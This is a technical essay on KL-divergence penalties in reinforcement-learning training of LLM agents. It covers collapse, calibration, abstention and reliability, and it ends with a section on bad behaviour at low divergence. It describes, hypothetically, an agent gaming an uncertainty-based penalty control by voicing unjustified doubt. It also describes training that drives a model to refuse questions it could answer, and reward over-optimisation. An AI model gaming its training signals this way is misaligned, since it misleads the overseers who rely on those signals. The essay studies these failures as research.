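WebRL, a 2024 method for training web agents, used a KL constraint to keep the new policy near an earlier one. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how agent training breaks down. Most of their agents used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. One task, Bandit, was a single-turn choice between an option that always gave a reward of 0.15 and one that gave a reward of 1 a quarter of the time. The other tasks took several turns. In the puzzle Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and in Frozen Lake, it crosses a grid on which it often slips. For WebShop, a simulated online shop, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model.

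Each round of training used eight starting situations, with 16 attempts at each of at most five turns. The baseline had a KL coefficient of 0.001. On Bandit and Sokoban, success rose at first and then collapsed. The agents' reasoning varied across attempts early in training, but later they repeated the same phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the *Echo Trap*, in which training keeps reinforcing a line of reasoning that earned reward until the policy produces little else. On WebShop, where the model did fairly well from the start, training did not collapse.

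Warning signs often appeared before the collapse. During PPO training on Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same situation dropped sharply at step 40, but the average reward did not fall until step 90, so a developer watching only the average would have noticed the problem 50 steps late. The size of the gradient spiked when training collapsed, and recovery after such a spike was unlikely.

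The penalty was probably too weak to prevent any of this. In Bandit, the risky option's average reward is 0.10 higher than the safe one's. At β = 0.001, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of choosing the risky option over the safe one by exp(0.10/0.001), or e^100, so even that policy would take the risky option practically every time. A stock phrase that raised the average reward by only 0.01 would become about 22,000 times as likely relative to the alternatives.

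Wang and colleagues then removed the penalty and, separately, raised the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens could gain more probability. They report that each change raised the success rate and prolonged stable training. Their full method, StarPO-S, combines both changes and trains only on the quarter of starting situations with the most varied results. Filtering alone also helped on Frozen Lake with PPO, where keeping 75% of the attempts extended stable training from 100 steps to 140 and keeping 50% prevented the collapse.

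It is unclear how much the penalty affected training before it was removed. The penalty used the k1 estimate of the KL divergence and was part of the training loss. If the code differentiated that estimate directly, the penalty's gradient averaged about zero, as Shah and colleagues showed for k1 in the loss, and removing the penalty eliminated little except noise.

### Small penalties in coding and search agents

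*Kevin* (2025) describes a model that writes code for graphics processors and refines it over four turns. During training, the model began to produce nonsensical and repetitive text, so the researchers added a penalty with β = 0.001 to GRPO's loss to keep the model near the base model. The reward levelled off, and they concluded that the penalty slowed learning. They instead set a low limit on the size of each gradient, which did control the instability.

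In *Turn-PPO* (2025), GRPO training often collapsed abruptly on two multi-turn tasks, especially with Qwen3, which reasons at length. Removing the KL term improved results slightly but only delayed the collapse. The researchers first suspected entropy collapse, but the spread of rewards during training suggested that this was not the main cause. They thought it mattered more that GRPO gives every turn of an attempt the same advantage. Turns differ in difficulty, so the policy can keep training on easy ones long after it has mastered them.

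Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*. They reproduced Search-R1, a standard recipe for training a model to search while it answers a question. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on two question-answering datasets. The model could take up to five turns, and each search returned three passages from Wikipedia. The original recipe used a β of 0.001 and their own method used 0.005, so they trained Search-R1 at both values and kept all other settings the same. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

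| Measure (%) | β = 0.001 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that exactly match the known answer | 37.36 | 36.61 |
| Questions where a search returned the answer | 45.79 | 45.45 |
| Correct answers among those questions | 65.98 | 63.31 |
| Share of correct answers supported by retrieved text | 76.9 | 74.4 |

Exact match fell by 0.75 points, which could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues don't report the variation across training runs for this comparison, but their own method's average had a standard deviation of 0.56 points across three seeds. If Search-R1 varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The result is good evidence that increasing β fivefold did not help much, but weak evidence that it did harm.

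The comparison also tests whether a stronger penalty preserves good behaviors that the reward doesn't measure, such as basing answers on retrieved text. On Bamboogle, Search-R1 training at β = 0.001 raised exact match from 12% to 28%, but the share of correct answers supported by retrieved text fell from 84.0% to 42.9% because the agent increasingly answered from memory. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, that share was no higher with the larger coefficient.

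The effect was probably small because both penalties were tiny. Liu and colleagues found that at β = 0.001, the KL part of GRPO's loss is typically about a thousandth the size of the part that carries the reward. Multiplying β by five would raise that to only about half a percent.

This makes the plateau in *Kevin* harder to explain, since the coefficient there was also 0.001. k3, GRPO's usual estimator, may have acted strongly on a few rare tokens. The earlier example of such a token had a weight of 499, which multiplied by 0.001 is about 0.5, comparable to a typical advantage. A penalty with little average influence could therefore still limit change at the rare tokens where a policy is learning something new. The plateau may also have occurred by chance in a single run.

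### When a penalty does help

*RETOOLSQL* is the main exception, since its database agent did about two points better with a small early penalty than with none. The results may differ because the studies had different training problems. In *RETOOLSQL* the policy lost its randomness within 40 steps, and penalizing divergence from a more random reference model directly opposes that loss. In *Turn-PPO* the problem seemed to be how GRPO assigns credit, and a KL penalty does not change the advantages GRPO computes.

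In some collapses, the policy's entropy rises instead of falling. While developing their method, Liu and colleagues adjusted the advantages of individual tokens according to whether a search had found the answer. In one version the adjustments were too large. The policy's entropy rose from 0.67 to 6.6 within 145 steps, its divergence from the reference model grew 440-fold, and the model broke down. The KL penalty, with β at 0.001, was active throughout but had almost no effect on the drift.

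They concluded that β should grow with the size of such adjustments and set it to 0.005. They also capped the adjustments at 10% of each token's advantage, so the experiment does not show how much the larger penalty contributed. Cutting one scaling factor from 0.5 to 0.2, with the largest adjustments otherwise unchanged, only delayed the explosion by about 100 steps. The cap removed the source of the instability, whereas a larger penalty alone would have had to counteract it at every update.

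A KL coefficient large enough to stop a collapse may also stop improvement, as happened in *ARMOR* at β = 1. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, a penalty for diverging from the base model kept a computer-use agent from adopting new tools. Neither result rules out a useful intermediate value, but no study has found one that reliably stabilises long agent tasks without lowering the reward.

### Terminal agents without a penalty

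The terminal agents in *TMAX* are the longest-running agents among these studies. Ivison and colleagues planned runs of 500 steps, but training often collapsed after about 300. A small KL penalty made these collapses less severe but lowered the reward. They do not report the penalty's coefficient, β, or the size of either effect, so readers cannot tell how much reward they gave up for the extra stability or whether a smaller β would have been a better compromise.

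Ivison and colleagues' way of choosing a final model may also have favoured training without a KL penalty. In the June 2026 version of the work, they tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the one with the best benchmark score. If a run peaked at step 300 and then collapsed, they would still report the score from step 300, so preventing the collapse would improve the result only if the run went on to beat that score. They think their runs would keep improving if training stayed stable, and they expect longer stable runs to produce significantly better agents.

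The final recipe, which set β to zero, improved models of four sizes. The table shows the percentage of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks solved, averaged over three attempts per task.

| Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| 4 billion | 16.5 | 25.1 |
| 9 billion | 21.0 | 33.0 |
| 27 billion | 42.7 | 44.9 |

Training without a penalty did not visibly damage related abilities. In the June version, the 9-billion-parameter model also improved from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and from 73.3% to 91.1% on competition mathematics with access to a terminal. It improved by at least nine points in each of four harnesses, including three not used in its training. These tests cover skills close to the training tasks, so they provide little evidence of whether the model kept unrelated abilities or its earlier cautious behavior.

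Like the developers of GLM-5, Moonshot AI trains its open-weight Kimi models without a KL penalty. According to Lambert, the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 also have no reference policy. Capable agents can therefore be trained without the penalty, but these recipes differ from others in too many ways to show what effect it would have had.

### Why long tasks shifted attention to the sampling policy

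Ivison and colleagues saw no instability in pilot experiments with fewer than five turns, but increasing instability beyond ten. Many terminal tasks take more than 20 turns. Long attempts make it harder to keep the policy being trained close to the one that produced the data.

Attempts at the same task can take very different amounts of time. In *TMAX*, each of an agent's 64 tool calls could run for up to two minutes, so the slowest possible attempt would spend more than two hours on commands alone. Processors would sit idle if training waited for every attempt to finish, so the program updates the weights while other attempts are still running. Some systems also let an attempt continue after an update, so that an older version of the policy generates the early turns and a newer one generates the rest.

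Differences between the two versions then build up as an attempt gets longer. Suppose their log-probabilities differ at each token by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 1,000 tokens, the log-ratio for the whole attempt has a standard deviation of 1.6, or a factor of about 5. Over 6,000 tokens, the standard deviation is 3.9, or a factor of about 48. The longer attempt is much poorer evidence of what the current policy would do, even though the mismatch at each token is the same.

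RAGEN provides some direct evidence that old data slows learning. Wang and colleagues found that agents that collected new attempts before every update learned faster and did better on variations of the task than agents that reused each batch for five or ten updates.

Even without a delay, the sampling and training software can compute different log-probabilities for the same tokens. Ivison and colleagues found large, frequent spikes in this difference when they trained Qwen3.5, whose hybrid architecture makes numerical differences more common. Calculating the model's last layer in 32-bit precision greatly reduced the spikes. Qwen3 8B did not show these spikes, but its training was also unstable, so numerical mismatch cannot fully explain the instability.

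A penalty on divergence from the reference model does not directly correct mismatch between the training program and the program that generates text. Suppose the training program and the reference model both give the next token a probability of 0.5, but the generating program gave it 0.4. The divergence from the reference model at that token is zero, so the penalty has no effect. But the ratio between the policy and the sampling policy is 1.25, which is already outside a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. A very strong penalty would reduce mismatch indirectly by slowing every change in the policy, but it would also slow useful learning.

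Other problems are unrelated to divergence. To save money, Ivison and colleagues ran the agents' software environments on the same machines that generated the text. Commands sometimes ran slowly because the machines were overloaded, which would not happen in a normal test. They also found that training was steadier with 32 attempts per task than with 8, even with the same total number of attempts per batch.

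### Masking by total variation

PPO's clipping was designed to limit drift from the sampling policy, but it relies on a probability ratio that is unreliable for rare tokens. Ivison and colleagues instead used divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which compares probabilities by their difference.

The total variation between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Calculating it exactly requires the whole vocabulary. DPPO uses a *binary* approximation that treats every token except the sampled one as a single alternative. With only two outcomes, the formula reduces to

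binary total variation = | policy(token) − sampling policy(token) |

The program masks (leaves out) the token if this difference exceeds the threshold, which was 0.1 in *TMAX*. A difference of 0.1 implies a KL divergence of at least 0.02 nats at that position. The examples below compare this rule with a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

| Sampling policy | Current policy | Ratio | Within the clipping range? | Difference | Masked by DPPO? |
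|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | No | 0.0009 | No |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.27 | No | 0.08 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.84 | Yes | 0.15 | Yes |

In the top row, the ratio is large although the policy has barely changed. Small numerical errors often produce such ratios when a probability is close to zero, and clipping can then discard tokens that matter for exploration. In the bottom row, the policy has moved much of the probability away from its usual choice, but the ratio still looks acceptable. Lambert describes the ratio for one token as a noisy, single-sample estimate of the divergence.

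The binary approximation can also miss a change. Suppose the sampling policy checks its output with probability 0.5, finishes with probability 0.3 and asks for help with probability 0.2. The current policy still checks with probability 0.5, but it asks for help with probability 0.5 and never finishes. If the sampled action was to check, the measured difference is zero, although the total variation across all three actions is 0.3. The approximation detects the change only when the sampled action was to finish or ask for help.

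The rule also allows very rare actions to become much more likely. An action's probability could rise from one in a million to nearly 10% without crossing the threshold, whereas clipping removes the incentive to raise it further once it has grown by a fifth. Other limits, such as a small learning rate, make such a large jump unlikely in one update. But DPPO's threshold alone does little to stop a rare, harmful action from becoming more likely, and the rule doesn't keep the policy near its original behaviour over many updates.

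In *TMAX*, runs with DPPO collapsed less than runs with GRPO. This is evidence that drift from the sampling policy was one cause of collapse, but training remained hard to stabilise even with DPPO, 32-bit precision and large groups combined. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Kimi also mask tokens, and Kimi's rule sets an allowed interval for the log-ratio.

### Average success and reliability

All these results are averages over tasks, so they do not show whether an agent can repeat a success. Suppose one agent always solves five of ten tasks and never solves the others, while a second solves each of the ten half the time. Both have a success rate of 50%. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on half the tasks, and the second does so on about 3%. For someone who processes invoices every week, the first agent is much more useful, at least for the tasks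 it can do.

The second agent would score higher on the common measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With five attempts, it would score 97%, compared with 50% for the first agent. Comparing pass@k with average success still gives some indication of repeatability. When Ivison and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on 250 of their training tasks, it solved 42% in a single attempt and 53% at least once in eight attempts. It therefore succeeded in about four out of five attempts on the tasks it solved at least once, and most of its failures came from tasks it never solved.

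None of the comparisons above isolates the effect of a KL penalty on reliability. The Search-R1 experiment changes only β, but Liu and colleagues had each agent choose the most likely token at every step during testing, so repeated attempts would give nearly the same answer. Wang and colleagues report average success over 256 starting situations. *TMAX* reports no scores for the agent trained with a penalty, and its error margins show how much the average varied between three runs of the benchmark. A proper test would train several agents at each of at least two coefficients and have every agent attempt each task many times.

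Theory suggests that the KL coefficient strongly affects reliability when it is large and barely affects it when it is small. The table applies the formula for the optimal policy, with rewards of 0 or 1, to two tasks that the reference model solves 25% and 5% of the time, respectively.

| β | One attempt succeeds (25% task / 5% task) | Five attempts all succeed (25% task / 5% task) |
|---|---|---|
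| 1 | 48% / 13% | 2% / under 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 90% / 60% | 60% / 8% |
| 0.2 | 98% / 89% | 90% / 55% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% / 99.9% | 99.9% / 99.6% |

At β = 0.3, an agent that solves the easier task 90% of the time still has a 40% chance of failing at least once in five attempts. Recent agent studies use much smaller coefficients, between 0.001 and 0.005. At those values, the ideal policy would almost never fail a task that the reference model can sometimes solve. If such small penalties affect reliability, they must do so by changing how training proceeds, since training stops well short of the ideal policy.

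A KL penalty could reduce an agent's success on tasks it has nearly mastered. When every attempt in a group succeeds, only the penalty still affects the policy, and it pulls the policy back towards a reference model that fails more often. Ivison and colleagues avoided this by using no KL penalty and excluding groups in which every attempt received the same reward.

Larger groups of attempts keep training the agent on its occasional failures for longer, which may improve reliability as well as stability. If an agent solves a task 95% of the time, a group of 8 attempts contains no failures in 66% of cases, and the agent learns nothing from that group. With 32 attempts, this happens in only 19% of cases.

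RAGEN's filtering could have the opposite effect. In Frozen Lake, where the reward is 0 or 1, the reward's standard deviation is 0.5 for a starting position the agent solves half the time and 0.3 for one it solves 90% of the time. Keeping only the quarter of positions with the most varied rewards would tend to drop those the agent usually solves, just when more practice could make it dependable. The average success rate could keep rising while many tasks stay at 90%, where the chance of five successes in a row is 59%.

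## Effects on calibration, diversity and abstention

An agent that sometimes fails is more useful if it can flag attempts that are likely to be wrong, or decline those tasks. A KL penalty in training can help preserve this ability if the reference model has it, but training can still destroy it in ways the usual penalty does little to prevent.

### Calibration, entropy and stated confidence

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the invoice agent processes 50 invoices and reports 80% confidence in each total. It is calibrated on this set if 40 totals are correct, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 30 are. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where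 a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower values are better for both.

Developers can estimate a model's confidence from what it writes, from the probability it assigns to its answer, or from how often repeated samples agree. These measures can conflict. For example, an agent may write that it is 95% sure of a total that it reproduces in only half of its attempts.

High output entropy does not always mean that the agent is likely to fail. Suppose the agent can list a folder with either of two commands and uses each half the time. The entropy is 0.69 nats, although both commands work. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that high uncertainty at a step may reflect either a lack of knowledge or several valid actions. The higher entropy that *RETOOLSQL* and KL-Cov preserved is therefore not evidence of better calibration.

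### What the optimal policy preserves

Suppose a digit on a scanned invoice is blurred and could be a 3 or an 8. The reference model writes 3 with probability 0.7, and 70% of the digits that look like this are 3s, so its probabilities are calibrated. Suppose also that training cannot teach the policy to tell the blurred 3s from the blurred 8s. Writing 3 earns an average reward of 0.7 and writing 8 earns 0.3, so the optimal policy's odds of writing 3 are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(0.4/β).

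| | Probability of writing 3 | How often 3 is right | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Optimum at β = 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The policy becomes more certain without reading the digit more accurately. Losing diversity also worsens calibration here, because a developer who treats agreement among samples as confidence would see about 95% at β = 0.2. A larger β reduces this overconfidence. At the much smaller coefficients common in recent agent studies, the optimal policy would write 3 every time.

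If the reward depends only on the answer, however, the formula multiplies the probabilities of all outputs with the same answer by the same factor. Statements of confidence such as "60% sure" and "95% sure" therefore keep the relative probabilities they had after that answer under the reference model. Without a penalty, the objective does not constrain these relative probabilities.

But confidence statements can become inaccurate even if they stay the same. Suppose the reference model is right half the time on some type of task and always gives its confidence as 50%. At β = 1, the optimal policy is right 73% of the time but still gives 50%, so it is underconfident. A KL penalty also cannot fix poor calibration in the reference model. If the reference model gives 95% on every task, the optimal policy will too.

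### Measurements after training

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO training on mathematics raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), by contrast, training on verifiable rewards reduced ECE on seven of eight test sets and lowered the average from 34.4 to 31.5 percentage points. But accuracy also rose, from 59.3% to 64.2%, which reduces an overconfident model's ECE even if its confidence does not change. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so its average confidence rose from about 94% to 96%.

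The same calculation helps explain a larger improvement in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Training OLMo-2-7B-Instruct to answer questions with verifiable rewards cut its ECE from 0.79 to 0.38, while accuracy rose from 16.4% to 61.7%. By this calculation, average confidence would have been about 95% before training and nearly 100% after. On other kinds of task, where accuracy barely changed, ECE stayed at 0.48. Adding a reward for calibrated confidence, a method called RLCR, lowered ECE to 0.09 on the training task and 0.20 on the other tasks, with nearly the same accuracy.

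Ordinary training does not fix overconfidence partly because, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes, a reward for correctness alone does not train the model to be less confident when it is wrong. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) adds that the starting model may not produce better-calibrated outputs to reinforce. Across 64 sampled outputs for each question, confidence varied too little for GRPO to select calibrated ones.

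None of these comparisons varies β, and few studies appear to measure calibration directly at several values of β. The argument that a stronger KL penalty preserves calibration therefore relies mainly on the formula.

### A score that rewards abstention

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, an agent loses nothing by guessing. A common remedy is to give 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the chance of being correct is q, the expected score for answering is

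m = q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

This is positive when q is above λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 50% at λ = 1, 82% at λ = 4.5 and 90% at λ = 9. A model that maximises its expected score should answer above the threshold and abstain below it.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty can teach a model to abstain on nearly every question, including those it answers well.

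Suppose λ is 4.5 and 80% of the training questions are hard, with a 25% chance of a correct answer. The rest are easy, with a 95% chance. Answering scores −3.13 on average for a hard question and +0.73 for an easy one, for an average of −2.36 across the whole set. Ideally, the model would learn to answer only the easy questions. But abstaining more often on every question also raises the score, and a model can learn that faster than it learns to tell hard questions from easy ones.

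### Why the reward and the penalty weaken together

Let p be the probability of answering and v its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Training changes v, and p changes by p(1 − p) for each unit of v. The expected reward is p · m, so its gradient is

gradient of reward = p(1 − p) · m

The reverse KL for this choice changes by v − v₀ for each unit of p, where v₀ is the reference model's log-odds of answering. Its gradient therefore contains the same factor:

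gradient of reverse KL = p(1 − p) · (v − v₀)

Subtracting β times the second from the first gives the total:

gradient of objective = p(1 − p) · [ m − β(v − v₀) ]

As p approaches zero, p(1 − p) does too, and the gradients from the reward and the penalty both shrink. The next table uses the average score of −2.36, a β of 0.01 and a reference model that answers 88% of the time. Negative values indicate a push towards abstaining, and positive values a push towards answering.

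| Probability of answering | Reward | Reverse KL penalty | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.59 | +0.0050 | +0.0038 |
| 0.1 | −0.21 | +0.0038 | +0.0078 |
| 0.01 | −0.023 | +0.00065 | +0.0087 |
| 0.0001 | −0.00024 | +0.000011 | +0.0088 |

The reverse KL penalty is much weaker than the reward in every row. It could balance the reward only at an extremely low answer rate, which Che and colleagues put at about 10⁻¹³ in one calculation with β = 0.01. A model that never answers diverges from this reference model by only 2.1 nats, a penalty of 0.02 at β = 0.01, while answering 88% of the questions loses about 2.1 points on average.

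The fading gradient also prevents the model from learning to answer easy questions again. When the probability of answering an easy question is p = 0.0001, the reward pushes it upward by only 0.00007, because the model almost never answers and so almost never earns the reward. An entropy bonus has the same weakness, since its gradient also contains p(1 − p).

Forward KL does not fade this way, because its gradient is p − p₀, where p₀ is the reference model's probability of answering. (Che and colleagues swap the two labels, so their "reverse KL" is forward KL here.) In the example, it would stop the decline at an answer rate of about 0.4%, which is very low but still leaves the model some successes to learn from.

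The k3 penalty in standard GRPO follows the gradient of forward KL on average, but it is unlikely to protect reliably. If the model answers with probability p = 0.0001, nearly all of the penalty's average gradient comes from samples in which it answers, and most batches would contain none. A program could avoid this by using the probabilities of both answering and abstaining to calculate the divergence.

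### The conditions for collapse

The proof requires three conditions:

- Answering every question loses score on average, which means that average accuracy is below λ/(1 + λ).
- Abstaining is an action that the model samples during training.
- The decisions for different questions depend on a shared score with a limited range, so lowering the answer rate on hard questions also lowers it on easy ones.

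If any one of these is missing, the collapse does not occur in the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse. For example, if each question had its own independent log-odds, the model would learn the correct decision for nearly all questions when β is small.

Abstaining scores zero and the average answer scores below zero, so the mean reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering. A developer who plots only the reward could mistake this collapse for steady improvement.

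GRPO introduces another distortion by dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. If only one of G attempts at a question gives an answer, its advantage is √(G − 1) when the answer is right and −√(G − 1) when it is wrong. With eight attempts this is ±2.65, whether λ is 1 or 9. The size of the penalty for errors therefore has no effect, and the model learns to answer when its chance of being right is above 50%, even if the intended threshold was 82%. Discarding groups in which every attempt has the same reward, a common practice in agent training, does not prevent this.

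### Collapse and recovery in language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. They chose the questions so that the model's accuracy was 15% to 35% on 80% of them and at least 90% on the rest. The threshold for answering was 82%. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the exact probability of each. They used a reverse KL penalty and ordinary policy-gradient training without GRPO's normalisation.

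On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates in all three runs. By update 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on them. The median probability of answering easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout, so the penalties for errors on hard questions had caused the collapse on easy ones in the main runs. At the end of the main runs, the reward gradient on a fixed test batch was exactly zero and the gradient of the KL penalty was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The reward gradient in the control was 108.

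These runs are good evidence of the mechanism, but Che and colleagues do not report their β. The evidence that ordinary values of β make little difference comes from theory and from simulations, in which values from 0.0001 to 0.01 produced nearly the same decline.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates. Its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates, then recovered to a median of 1.0 by the end of training, although the mean was only 0.65. The theory allows for such a recovery because the model can slowly learn from its few remaining answers to favour questions it gets right, until answering is again better on average than abstaining. The recovery time grows exponentially with how much the model has to change, and the smaller model did not recover within 8,000 updates.

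### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c, and the score is

score = α · correct + 1 − (correct − c)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. The expected score changes by 2(q − c) for each unit of c, so training moves the report towards the true chance of being right. The gradient has no factor that vanishes when the model stops answering, because it always answers. Only after training does the developer apply the threshold and withhold answers with low confidence.

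The weight α has to be above 1. With α = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence scores 1. The model could therefore raise its score by answering hard questions wrongly and reporting 0% confidence. With α = 2, the first model scores 1.39 on average and the second still scores 1.

RLCR rewards both correctness and calibration, and the balance between them matters in practice. In one RLCR run reported in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), accuracy peaked around step 400 and then fell while the Brier score kept improving.

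With α = 2, Che and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on every measure. The share of questions it would answer at the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In its single run, the larger model would answer 98% of questions, with 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. A small linear layer computed the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment does not show that a model would learn to state calibrated confidence in words.

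All the language-model runs used one model family, short questions and data chosen to meet the first condition. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in free text. They cite two other methods, TruthRL and TIAR, that reduced false answers without runaway refusal. Both used λ = 1, which lowers the threshold to 50%, and their training data may not have met the first condition.

For a multi-step agent, the KL penalty can also make abstaining more attractive. An attempt of many turns accumulates divergence, but an immediate refusal adds almost none if the reference model would refuse in the same words. If an attempt diverges by K nats, it is worthwhile only when

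q > (λ + βK) / (1 + λ)

The 30-turn attempt in the earlier example diverged by 12 nats. With λ = 1, the threshold rises from 50% to 74% when β = 0.04, but only to 50.6% when β = 0.001.

### How uncertainty builds up over a task

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample showing that calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration over a whole task. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps, each correct 98% of the time, and reports 98% confidence at every step. Its confidence is well calibrated at each step, but the share of attempts with no errors depends on how the errors are distributed. That share is 55% if errors are independent, 98% if they always occur together, and 40% if no attempt contains more than one.

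Early choices also carry their uncertainty forward. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of a decision into two parts:

total entropy = entropy given earlier decisions + information shared with earlier decisions

Suppose the invoice agent picks one of two text-extraction tools with equal probability and then always writes the matching script. The script's entropy is zero given the tool, but 0.69 nats across attempts, all of it due to the choice of tool. Measuring entropy only at the second step would miss the uncertainty about whether the tool was right.

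*UProp* estimates the inherited part of the uncertainty by sampling ten trajectories, with ten alternative decisions at each step, and measuring how much the alternatives differ. It tests the estimate with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen success. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. On tasks in a Linux system, *UProp* averaged 0.771 across five models, against 0.748 for the best simpler method. Removing the inherited part lowered AUROC by 4 to 7 percentage points. The gain over simpler methods is modest for a procedure that needs so many extra samples.

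### Predicting failure before the end

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Last Step Matters* whether uncertainty can reveal a failing attempt early enough to intervene. They tested five open-weight models on difficult research questions, with up to 80 searches and page visits per attempt. The agents stated their confidence at every step. At the end of an attempt, this confidence separated successes from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure of uncertainty had an AUROC above 0.60, and after 90% of the steps all were still below 0.70.

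The agents often abandoned one line of search and started another. On one benchmark, 87% of attempts contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5. If an agent later drops a line of search, its confidence in that line is a poor guide to whether its final answer is correct. Confidence was much more strongly linked to correctness after the last switch.

The agents' confidence separated successes from failures well but was poorly calibrated. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77% and their success rate was 31%. At the end, confidence had fallen to 65%, still about twice the success rate. AUROC doesn't measure this gap because it depends only on how the attempts rank by confidence.

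Early confidence was more informative in command-line tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models. Li and colleagues suggest that commands commit the agent to a path by changing files, and they found fewer switches in these tasks. Oh and colleagues found much weaker signals in simulated customer service, where the AUROC for whole conversations ranged from 0.47 to 0.69 across two models and two types of service. Lin and colleagues report that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict reliability better than the step number alone.

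### Uncertainty as a control signal

A training program could use an agent's uncertainty to set the KL coefficient, but it is not obvious whether uncertainty should lower or raise it. A lower coefficient would let the agent explore where it is uncertain, while a higher one would keep it close to familiar behaviour when it is likely to make a mistake. Archer and the method of Vassoyan and colleagues use token probabilities to weaken the penalty where the agent is uncertain. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty does not address overconfidence.

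Weak early signals are less of a problem in training than in a running agent. A training program updates the policy after an attempt ends, so it can use the more informative final confidence. But by then it also has the reward, which directly measures whether the attempt succeeded, so uncertainty would be useful only if it added information, such as which successes were lucky. A program that adjusts divergence while the agent is working doesn't have the final confidence, and on research tasks it would be acting on a signal only slightly better than chance.

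The policy may also learn to influence the uncertainty signal that sets β. Suppose the program subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and reduces β whenever the agent states low confidence. An agent that would otherwise lose 0.48 over a 30-turn attempt could then avoid much of that loss by expressing doubt, even if the doubt was unjustified. Using the frozen reference model's uncertainty instead removes this incentive, but that uncertainty becomes less relevant as the policy improves.

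*SELAUR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts uncertainty into the reward instead. It measures uncertainty by combining the entropy of each token's distribution, the probability of the most likely token and the gap between the two highest token probabilities. Successful attempts keep their ordinary reward. In a failed attempt, each step earns a reward of up to 0.95 in proportion to its uncertainty, which encourages the agent to keep exploring where it was uncertain.

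With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised success in the simulated shop WebShop to 76.6%, from 67.6% with GiGPO, a method that assigns credit to individual steps. The gains on household tasks and with a 7-billion-parameter model were 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. A variant that gave negative rewards in failed attempts also reached 75.4% in WebShop, so much of the gain there may come from distinguishing between failed steps rather than favouring uncertain ones. On the household tasks, that variant did worse than GiGPO. The experiments measured task success and entropy, not whether the agents became better at recognising their own failures.

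## Why staying close to the reference model can fail to prevent bad behaviour

A policy can behave badly even while its KL divergence from the reference model stays low. In most of the failures described so far, by contrast, the KL penalty was too weak to matter or the policy had already moved far from the reference model, as in the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Failures at low divergence can happen because the reference model gives bad actions some probability, the reward contains very large errors, or small changes in behaviour add up to a large effect on the world.

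### A reference model that predicts trusted people

A reference model is often mainly a predictor of human behaviour, trained on what people have written. Developers want the agent to stay close to how those people actually behave (the *trusted policy*), but the KL penalty measures divergence from the model's predictions. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty can fail in unfamiliar situations because of this difference.

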